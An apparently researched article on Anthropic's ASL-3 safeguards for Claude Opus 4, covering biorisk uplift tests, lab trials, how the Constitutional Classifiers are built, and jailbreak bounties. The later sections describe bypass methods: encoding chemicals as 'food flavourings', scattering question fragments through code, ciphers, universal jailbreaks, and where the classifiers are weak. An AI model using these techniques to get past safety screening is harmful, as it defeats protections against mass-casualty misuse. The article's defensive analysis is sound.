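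Simple mechanical rules would have worked badly. If crossing any one cutoff were enough to trigger ASL-3, the saturated Virology Capabilities Test would have triggered it for Claude Sonnet 4, and for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it. If the planning trial alone had decided the matter, Claude Opus 4 would have stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic avoided both results by using judgement, but this makes it hard to predict how the rule will be applied. A reader can infer that an uplift of 1.70 was low enough for ASL-2 and 2.53 was not, at least alongside the other evidence. The policy doesn't indicate what Anthropic would do with a model at 2.0 or 2.2.

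The policy is supposed to bind the company in advance. But a developer that wants to sell a model widely has an incentive to read mixed results favourably, and outsiders cannot easily show that it has done this if no published number decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If a model is just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until ASL-3 measures are in place, but that decision is also left to the officer's discretion.

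When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around its original idea that preset thresholds could give the industry clear points to coordinate around, according to the news site AINews. The Claude 4 decisions are an early example, since two models on the same side of most cutoffs received different safeguards.

### Nearly level in software

A general gap in ability does not explain the split either. thezvi noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 matched Claude Opus 4 only some of the time, and suspected that the pattern was informative. Most of the close results were in software and machine learning. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solved an average of 15.4 of the 42 difficult software problems, against 16.6 for Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 on the research tasks modelled on Anthropic's own work, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4. It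 also did slightly better at the hard version of a forecasting problem and at improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task.

Claude Sonnet 4 was further behind on other tasks. Its best run made the performance-critical code about 42 times faster, compared with 73 times for Claude Opus 4, and its compiler passed 53% of the basic tests, compared with 64% for Opus 4's. It sped up the training of a small language model by an average of 1.9 times, while an expert's solution sped it up four times. It roughly reached the threshold for training the simulated robot. Anthropic concluded from these results that Claude Sonnet 4 was well below the level at which it could replace a junior researcher.

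One of these tests could have had consequences for security. As an early warning for its autonomy thresholds, Anthropic uses a checkpoint, which is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It aims to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time its models reach the checkpoint. On one of the two checkpoint tests, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 attempts (28%), above the limit of 20%. Anthropic decided that this test had become too easy to be useful, and the model stayed below the limit on the other one, the difficult software problems. The company was in any case introducing ASL-3 security for Claude Opus 4 on the same day.

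### Two models with different screening

As a result, customers could choose between two closely related models with different protections. Anthropic used real-time classifiers, which are separate language models, to screen Claude Opus 4's prompts and answers. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic kept the ASL-2 measures for Claude Sonnet 4.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 differed little in how they handled harmful requests. Anthropic ran tens of thousands of simple prompts that clearly broke its usage policy, on subjects from ransomware to violence. Claude Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly to 98.99% of them, compared with 98.43% for Claude Opus 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. Anthropic attributed part of Claude Opus 4's slightly worse result to its greater ability in biology, and the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology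 prompts. But single, simple prompts do not test resistance to persistent misuse, which ASL-3 is meant to provide.

The difference matters more to biologists. If a classifier blocks a legitimate question on Claude Opus 4, a vetted organisation that already has a relationship with Anthropic can get an exemption from some of the screening. Other users can switch to Claude Sonnet 4, as thezvi suggested to anyone who found the restrictions too annoying. Claude Sonnet 4 also cost a fifth as much at launch, at $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output. However, it is worse at biology than Claude Opus 4.

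Anthropic itself recommended the same switch on its help page for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model with ASL-3 filters. It tells blocked users there that they can continue with Claude Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures" and may be able to help. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, from May 2026, the Hacker News user pell reported seeing the same offer from Claude Opus 4.7 after a question about developing a vaccine.

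People with harmful intentions can also switch to Claude Sonnet 4, so allowing the switch is safe only if that model is well below the threshold. Anthropic judged in May 2025 that it was, but better techniques can draw more ability out of the same model weights. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the six-month trigger for a new comprehensive assessment also applied to existing models.

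## What planning tests can show about real weapons risk

None of Anthropic's own tests behind the two decisions took place in a laboratory. Anthropic admitted in the system card that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Test scores could overstate the danger if beginners can't carry out the plans a model helps them write, or understate it if a model is more useful to someone stuck halfway through an experiment than to someone drafting a plan.

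### Epoch AI's critique of the tests

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg examined this problem for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They compared how eight AI developers tested for biological risk and asked whether the results gave strong evidence that a language model could help an amateur build a weapon.

Benchmarks, which are fixed questions with automatic grading, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023 models scored below human experts on most of the public benchmarks, but by mid-2025 they clearly outscored the experts.

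Some benchmarks also imitate laboratory work poorly. In one part of LAB-Bench, a model must find errors that the designers planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because its questions cover practical troubleshooting. They thought Anthropic was wrong to call that test saturated, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. Anthropic seems to have meant only that Claude had exceeded the experts' average, the only threshold it had set for the test.

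The private tests were harder to judge because developers published so little about them. Anthropic released neither the grading rubric for the planning trial nor the range of possible scores. It also didn't define "raw uplift", for which it set a limit of 0.8. Ho and Berg suggested that the term meant the gain in score divided by the score with the model. They found this definition unnatural, but it exactly matches Anthropic's other upper limit, a fivefold uplift, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The two limits would then be the same limit in different units, which is a better explanation than reading 0.8 as an average score of 80%.

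Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric for a weapons plan could help an attacker, but the range of scores could be published without that risk. Ho and Berg also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions. Even so, they found Anthropic's account the most complete of the eight. It covered ten tests for Claude Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had run such tests.

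No developer's published tests measured hands-on skill, and the tests barely covered access to a laboratory. This was the largest gap, and better reporting would not have closed it. The planning trial may have covered how someone would get access, but getting equipment is much harder than planning to get it.

### Why weak evidence could justify ASL-3

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because the policy requires Anthropic to show that a model is safe, and a knowledge test can show this only if the model fails it.

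A good score on a planning test does not show whether an attacker would also have the skill, materials and equipment to carry out the plan. Claude Opus 4 scored too well for Anthropic to rule out the risk using these tests, so Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections.

The planning trial is better evidence for clearing Claude Sonnet 4 than for restricting Claude Opus 4. If a model improved people's plans only a little, it would probably help them little in a laboratory too, unless it was better at solving practical problems than at planning. But even people whose plans improved a lot might still fail there.

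The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raised this problem in January 2025, before Claude Opus 4 was released. It warned that rapid gains on tests of this kind made large-scale risks harder to rule out in near-future models, although it was still uncertain how much the models would help novices in practice.

This reasoning has a drawback. Models keep getting better at tests on paper, so with those tests alone, Anthropic could never rule out that a model as strong as Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, however little such models helped in real laboratories. Anthropic had said it might return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2, but it would have needed a different kind of evidence to do so.

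### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives examples such as subtle visual cues about the timing of a reaction and steps that a written protocol leaves out. Sceptics argue that a chatbot can't pass this on in text, so a beginner with a perfect protocol would still fail. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, said that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

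Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstate this barrier. Expert virologists consider manual skill important, but not clearly more important than other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge also isn't manual, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers part of it in words.

Sceptics also point out that a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. One answer is that many people already have access to a laboratory. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of questions about hazardous knowledge, argues that automation and outsourcing may lower the material barriers and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them.

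In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the term “tacit knowledge” groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner would need to learn each one.

| Skill | Time to acquire it |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
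| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, listed at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier. But they claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, which many people already learn. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems.

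These figures show that basic skills are common, but they are weaker evidence about a lone attacker, because most students learn with teachers and in working laboratories. SecureBio also builds virology tests that AI developers use, so it has some stake in whether that knowledge matters. Neither side can settle the argument by classifying skills. The policy question is whether a beginner with a model gets further in lab work than one without, and researchers can measure that directly.

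### Two trials in real laboratories

In 2024, Anthropic ran a very small pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Because the internet-only group succeeded at nearly everything, Claude had little room to help, so the pilot gave almost no information about uplift. The results do weakly suggest that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than sceptics think, at least for easy work.

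*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial. It began five weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4 and lasted eight weeks. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

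Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick out the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Their five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous pathogen. Three tasks formed the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The available models included Claude Opus 4 and others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

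Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio funded this trial and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without them (6.6%). On its main measure, then, the trial found no advantage from the models. The other results were more favourable to them:

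- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions.
- The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models had got that far.
- When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models got in the way, to 2.62.

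Small gains on each task could compound over a long process. If models made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost 2.9 times as likely to succeed. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the same analysis estimated a gain of 1.32 times for the complete core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

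### What the result means for Claude Opus 4

The laboratory trial is a good reason to doubt that the large uplift in Anthropic's planning trial would carry over to physical work. A similar gap appears between the laboratory trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices only on computer tasks and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

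But the trial does not show that Claude Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. Participants could switch between models, so the trial produced no separate estimate for Claude Opus 4. They also had about 156 hours in the laboratory, while Anthropic's policy assumes attackers with money and up to a year. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% of the group with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

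Beginners could also have done better in the trial than they would outside it, because the organisers provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process. These conditions helped both groups, so their effect on the difference between the groups is hard to predict.

Anthropic's acceptable limit in the planning trial was an uplift of 2.8, just above the top of the laboratory estimate, 2.62. The two numbers are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic's is a ratio of scores for a written plan and the other is a ratio of success rates at a typical task. Even if the scales matched, the top of the estimate would be close to the limit, and the policy requires a margin. The laboratory results would have given Anthropic a better argument for ASL-2 than it had in May 2025, but probably not a conclusive one.

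### What it means for later models

Whether the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. Better advice would help only a little if they lacked manual skill, but a more accurate model could help much more if the advice was wrong.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague re-examined participants' chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, a problem a model could in principle solve on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the correct materials but only 12 had completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt,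 so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Bad advice therefore explains part of the failure. The difficulty of the work also contributed, since 17 people had a workable approach and still did not succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. That is a good reason not to extend the 2025 result to newer models, but it does not show that novices using those models would succeed, because the researchers compared advice and did not repeat the experiment.

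Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Much of the newer work still takes place on a computer. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), for example, tests how well models plan DNA assembly and notes that it does not directly measure whether they improve laboratory results.

Even a large uplift in a laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Few people want to carry out such an attack, as the risk researcher David Manheim pointed out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources.

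Laboratory trials are also slow compared with model releases. An organiser of the 2025 trial, writing for METR (2026), put the cost at $1.9 million and said that four people had worked on the trial for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. The organiser also urged companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since classifiers take months to develop and they improve with use. This advice supports Anthropic's decision to prepare ASL-3 early. The organiser accepted that a company might tolerate a somewhat higher risk between trials if misuse is unlikely, because it can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls, though not on a stolen copy.

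## The classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Under ASL-2, Anthropic relied mainly on training Claude to refuse harmful requests, and almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak that got around those refusals. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added real-time classifiers outside the model, called Constitutional Classifiers, which block only a narrow class of content. Someone who persuades Claude to answer a prohibited question still has to get the answer past the classifiers.

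Anthropic's researchers had also tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that what the model learned did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. A separate classifier is also easier to update, because Anthropic can retrain it without changing how it trains Claude.

### From written rules to training examples

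The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. The one for Claude Opus 4 sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to the weapons Anthropic worries about, and clearly permitted uses. Anthropic keeps secret the details of the biological threats it guards against, but Sharma and colleagues printed an example constitution for chemical weapons, which has two groups, harmful and harmless.

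The harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless list is much longer and includes common medicines, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory work. It also includes plainly harmful requests, such as those for help building a homemade gun, planning a school shooting or hacking into hospitals, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons and needs examples of other harmful text that it should let through. Anthropic relies on Claude's own training to make it refuse those requests.

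Anthropic turns the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes prompts for every category in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals, which would spoil the training data.
2. Language models and other tools vary the examples without changing their meaning. They translate them, paraphrase them, wrap them in known jailbreak techniques and combine several of these changes.
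3. The researchers add a pool of ordinary, harmless prompts and answers, which they collected from contractors and not from customers' conversations.
4. They fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples until it can distinguish the classes.

In the research, the last step worked best when it started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Models already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because that training had taught them a different definition of harm. Such a model might treat every mention of explosives as harmful even when the constitution prohibits only chemical weapons.

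Including the harmless examples improved detection of attacks by more than 40%, as well as helping to spare ordinary users. The researchers set the threshold for blocking as low as they could without stopping too many harmless conversations. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons work, they have to set the threshold higher, and more real weapons questions get through.

### How the system decides to block

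The published design uses one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The input classifier receives the prompt inside a template that describes the task, then completes a sentence stating whether the text is harmful. The researchers also trained it to block attempts to set up a code or cipher with Claude, because the output classifier might not recognise an encoded harmful answer.

The output classifier works while Claude is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. To train it, the researchers gave every partial answer the same label as the full answer. They then gradually changed which estimate counted:

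*score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far*

Training on the highest estimate from the beginning could be unstable, so the researchers started with the current estimate and shifted to the highest by raising the weight ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The highest estimate matches how the system works in use, because a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer permanently.

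When a classifier stops an answer partway, the user has already seen the text before the cut-off. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, that text was already harmful in 1.17% of cases.

Suppose a student asks Claude Opus 4 how vaccines train the immune system. The input classifier gives the question a low score, Claude begins to answer, and the output classifier's estimate stays low throughout. The student gets a normal answer and sees no sign of the screening.

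Suppose another user asks for instructions for making a dangerous virus. The input classifier should give this prompt a high score, and the system then blocks it. If the user disguises the request as something innocent, the input classifier may miss it, but Claude may still refuse. If Claude answers, the output classifier's score should rise as the answer becomes more specific, until the system stops the response.

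The hard cases are in the sensitive middle group, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask the same question about a virus. The classifiers process only the text, which is why Anthropic grants exemptions to vetted organisations.

### What the classifiers are not meant to stop

Because Anthropic was worried about sustained help, the classifiers do not target single, commonly available facts. Anthropic's example is the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though it says its safeguards often block such questions anyway.

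The classifiers also do not screen for harmful subjects unrelated to these weapons, such as fraud, or for weapons that could not kill on the same scale, such as guns. Claude Opus 4 had only the ASL-2 measures for these.

Even for mass-casualty weapons, Anthropic concedes that its narrow focus leaves protection weaker where an attacker needs only a little guidance or takes a route to a weapon that it didn't plan for. It considers both cases less likely than the long projects it focused on, though it is unsure how much less.

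The classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, which was the largest gap in the protections. In May 2025 Anthropic was still evaluating whether to extend them to some of the other three kinds of weapon in the threshold, which are chemical, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic had already built classifiers for chemical weapons and invited the public to attack them, so the technique was not the obstacle. But biology was the only one of the four fields in which Anthropic had done its own testing. Anthropic also read its policy as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, not on every route. That reading makes a biology-only launch defensible, but the "ASL-3 protections" covered less than the name "CBRN-3" suggests.

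### How much of biology they covered

Before the release, Anthropic checked whether the classifiers recognised a broad range of harmful biology questions. It counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or Claude's answer, which is reasonable because the user does not get a full answer in either case.

| Set of questions | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set about hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
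| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's internal biology uplift trial | 100% |

The two lower figures are not necessarily evidence of large gaps, because Anthropic did not aim to block everything in those sets. Their designers deliberately left out the most dangerous material, since publishing it would itself have been a risk. WMDP contains proxies for hazardous knowledge, and the Virology Capabilities Test omits some clearly hazardous information. A working virologist might ask many of the remaining questions. A classifier that blocked all of them would probably make the model useless to biologists, and blocking nearly three-quarters of a virology test already suggests that the filter reached well into ordinary research.

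The internal trial concerned planning an attack of the kind Anthropic feared, so its 100% is the most relevant of the three results. It is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic published neither the questions nor how many there were. For the two public sets, Anthropic did not break down what got through, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers missed mostly harmless questions, which would make 64.6% a good result, or the more hazardous ones, which would make it a poor one.

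These questions were also plainly worded, so they test only whether the classifiers recognise a subject. Separate tests would have to show whether they also catch disguised questions.

### From the prototype to the launch version

Most of Anthropic's public evidence for the method came from systems earlier than the one it launched. The January 2025 research paper describes two of them. Outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking one, a prototype whose classifiers Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its larger models at the time. The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

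Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with more training data, more variations of each example and a much longer list of what counts as harmless. It added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the researchers tested it only with automated attacks. The large human trial, which ran for thousands of hours, tested an earlier system.

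To make the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 still more practical, Anthropic used smaller ones than in the systems that people had attacked and aimed for fewer false positives. It warned that the result might be less robust. The warning was justified, because larger classifiers in the research caught more attacks at the same rate of false positives, and a lower limit on false positives generally means a higher threshold for blocking. Better training data can make up for some of the lost robustness, and the launch candidate blocked more of a stored set of old attacks than the prototype had.

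Anthropic did not say which models it used for the launch version, but a later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives a likely answer. It describes a "last-generation" system in which a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 screened prompts and a still smaller internal model screened answers. That system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model Anthropic used to test its ASL-3 classifiers before releasing Claude Opus 4. But its rules covered all four kinds of weapon, so it can't have been identical to the launch version, which covered only biological weapons.

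### Screening the whole exchange

The last-generation design was vulnerable because its output classifier evaluated each answer without the prompt. An attacker could tell Claude to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, and without that instruction the answer would look like cookery. Attackers could also scatter pieces of a question through a block of code and have Claude reassemble them.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt before Claude responds, then keeps checking the answer in small batches of tokens, together with the conversation that led to it. That context makes the "food flavourings" much easier to recognise. Serious bypasses per attempt fell by about half, but the new classifier needed more compute because a larger model now had to process every answer.

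To reduce the compute needed, the researchers split the screening into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which decides whether to block it. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a check by the second. In this version, the first classifier passed on about 10% of traffic.

The final design replaces the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. As Claude generates text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

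*probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. But the probe depends on one model's activations, so a new Claude model presumably needs a new probe.

Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole exchange. A harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer or a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for an opening that appears equally often in both. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger it, and gave the most weight to the places where the probe scored harm as most likely. With this weighting, the penalty is almost zero for scoring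 the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but large for a confident false alarm.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

These are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, and a positive score suggests harm. For example, a made-up probe score of 2 and classifier score of −4 combine to give 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the stronger classifier can correct a false alarm from the probe. Combining the two works well because they share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do.

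Cunningham and colleagues say that this system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. In December 2025 they tested it on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores live conversations without affecting what users receive. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for further screening, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, refers to a deployment that month without calling it a shadow deployment, and estimates that the system would add about 1% more computation if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic.

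Accounts of the finished system differ. The abstract for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calls the two-stage system without the probe "production-grade" and treats probes as a further exploration. The 0.036% refusal rate it reports is for the two-stage system without the probe.

### The screening in use by late 2026

By 2026 the screening covered more than biological weapons. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI and distillation (using one model's answers to train another), according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

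Anthropic has also changed what happens after a classifier flags a question. On Claude Fable 5, a flagged biology question triggers a "fallback" to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that made these fallbacks much rarer, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported similar routing when it covered the September release. A fallback is less disruptive than a block, because a biologist with a legitimate question may still get a useful answer. But, as with the earlier switch to Claude Sonnet 4, its safety depends on the model that takes over.

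Anthropic's latest models still have special protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against such misuse as Claude Opus 5. It also says that it treats Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model might help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons.

Less is public about how the current classifiers work. The security company NeuralTrust describes Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity screening as a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier, the structure Cunningham and colleagues developed to screen for weapons content. Anthropic may well use the same structure for biology on that model, but NeuralTrust's description covers only cybersecurity.

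## How bypasses are found and repaired

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to stop every attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper that Anthropic helped to fund, noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of their release. A decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition had brought little progress. The paper therefore proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing a few examples.

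To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must show that it will find and repair jailbreaks before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic cited this requirement as one reason it does not read the standard as demanding safeguards that work 100% of the time.

Repairing jailbreaks after the fact is a poor defence if a single answer can do serious harm. Peng and colleagues thought it would work better when an attacker needs help over a long period, as Anthropic expects a beginner doing weapons work would. A jailbreak that lasts a few days would give such an attacker only part of the help they need.

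### What testers achieved against earlier systems

Anthropic ran its largest tests with human attackers before it built the launch version. For the first, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and it counts 183 of them as active. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, using any jailbreak they liked. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the prototype to answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

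The second test was a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

HackerOne ran the challenge with Anthropic, and its account, *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, gives the total number of participants as 339. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the four successful teams, but HackerOne reports that only one used a single universal jailbreak. Another team's jailbreak was borderline universal, and the other two teams each used several separate ones. The four teams shared $55,000 in rewards.

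Even a tester who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. An automatic grader scored the testers' answers, and they could use the scores to adjust their approach. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question, and a real attacker would not have it. But the challenge lasted only eight days, while Anthropic expects a real weapons project to take weeks or months.

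The answers that passed were usually less detailed than those of an unguarded model. Anthropic's grader counted specific details, such as a temperature or a type of protocol, that often appear in unguarded answers. Across the eight questions, the passing answers earned about 69% as many points as the unguarded ones. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the unguarded score was slightly lower, at 4.4 against 4.8 for the passing answers. Anthropic acknowledges that testers moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the gap partly reflects when they stopped.

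The main weakness of this evidence, as Anthropic warned, is that neither of these systems was the one it deployed, which was smaller and more permissive. The launch version also screened for biological weapons, and the earlier study found that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others. The 50-hour average is therefore only a rough guide to how long an attack on Claude Opus 4 would take.

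### Tests of the launch version

Anthropic tested its release candidate against successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, using only those that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the prototype from the invited study. The share that got through was therefore about three-quarters lower.

In another automated test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, which produced 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7%, so about 30 got through. Both results show that the new system worked well against old attacks, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work against someone who can study it and adapt.

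Human testers also attacked the new classifiers, though for less time. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited experienced testers to try an unreleased version of them on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The program ran until 18 May, four days before the launch of Claude Opus 4.

Perrigo reported on launch day that the bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had since patched. In its own report, Anthropic wrote that the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had effective remedies for all of them. The information testers obtained was usually much worse than an unguarded model's, though the difference varied.

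Anthropic also tested how useful one expert's jailbreak would be to beginners. It split 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group.

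The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the jailbreak. The people who used it also had technical problems at first, so Anthropic gave them an extra day. Still, the model without safeguards made a detectable difference in groups of the same size, so this jailbreak probably removed much of the model's usefulness. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

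### Looking for new bypasses after release

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it relied mainly on paid testers, automated monitoring and outside investigators to learn about jailbreaks that its own tests had missed.

On launch day, Anthropic moved its bounty testers to Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on and how good the answers were. Anthropic calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. Testers could expect to earn less on average, since many people who try find nothing.

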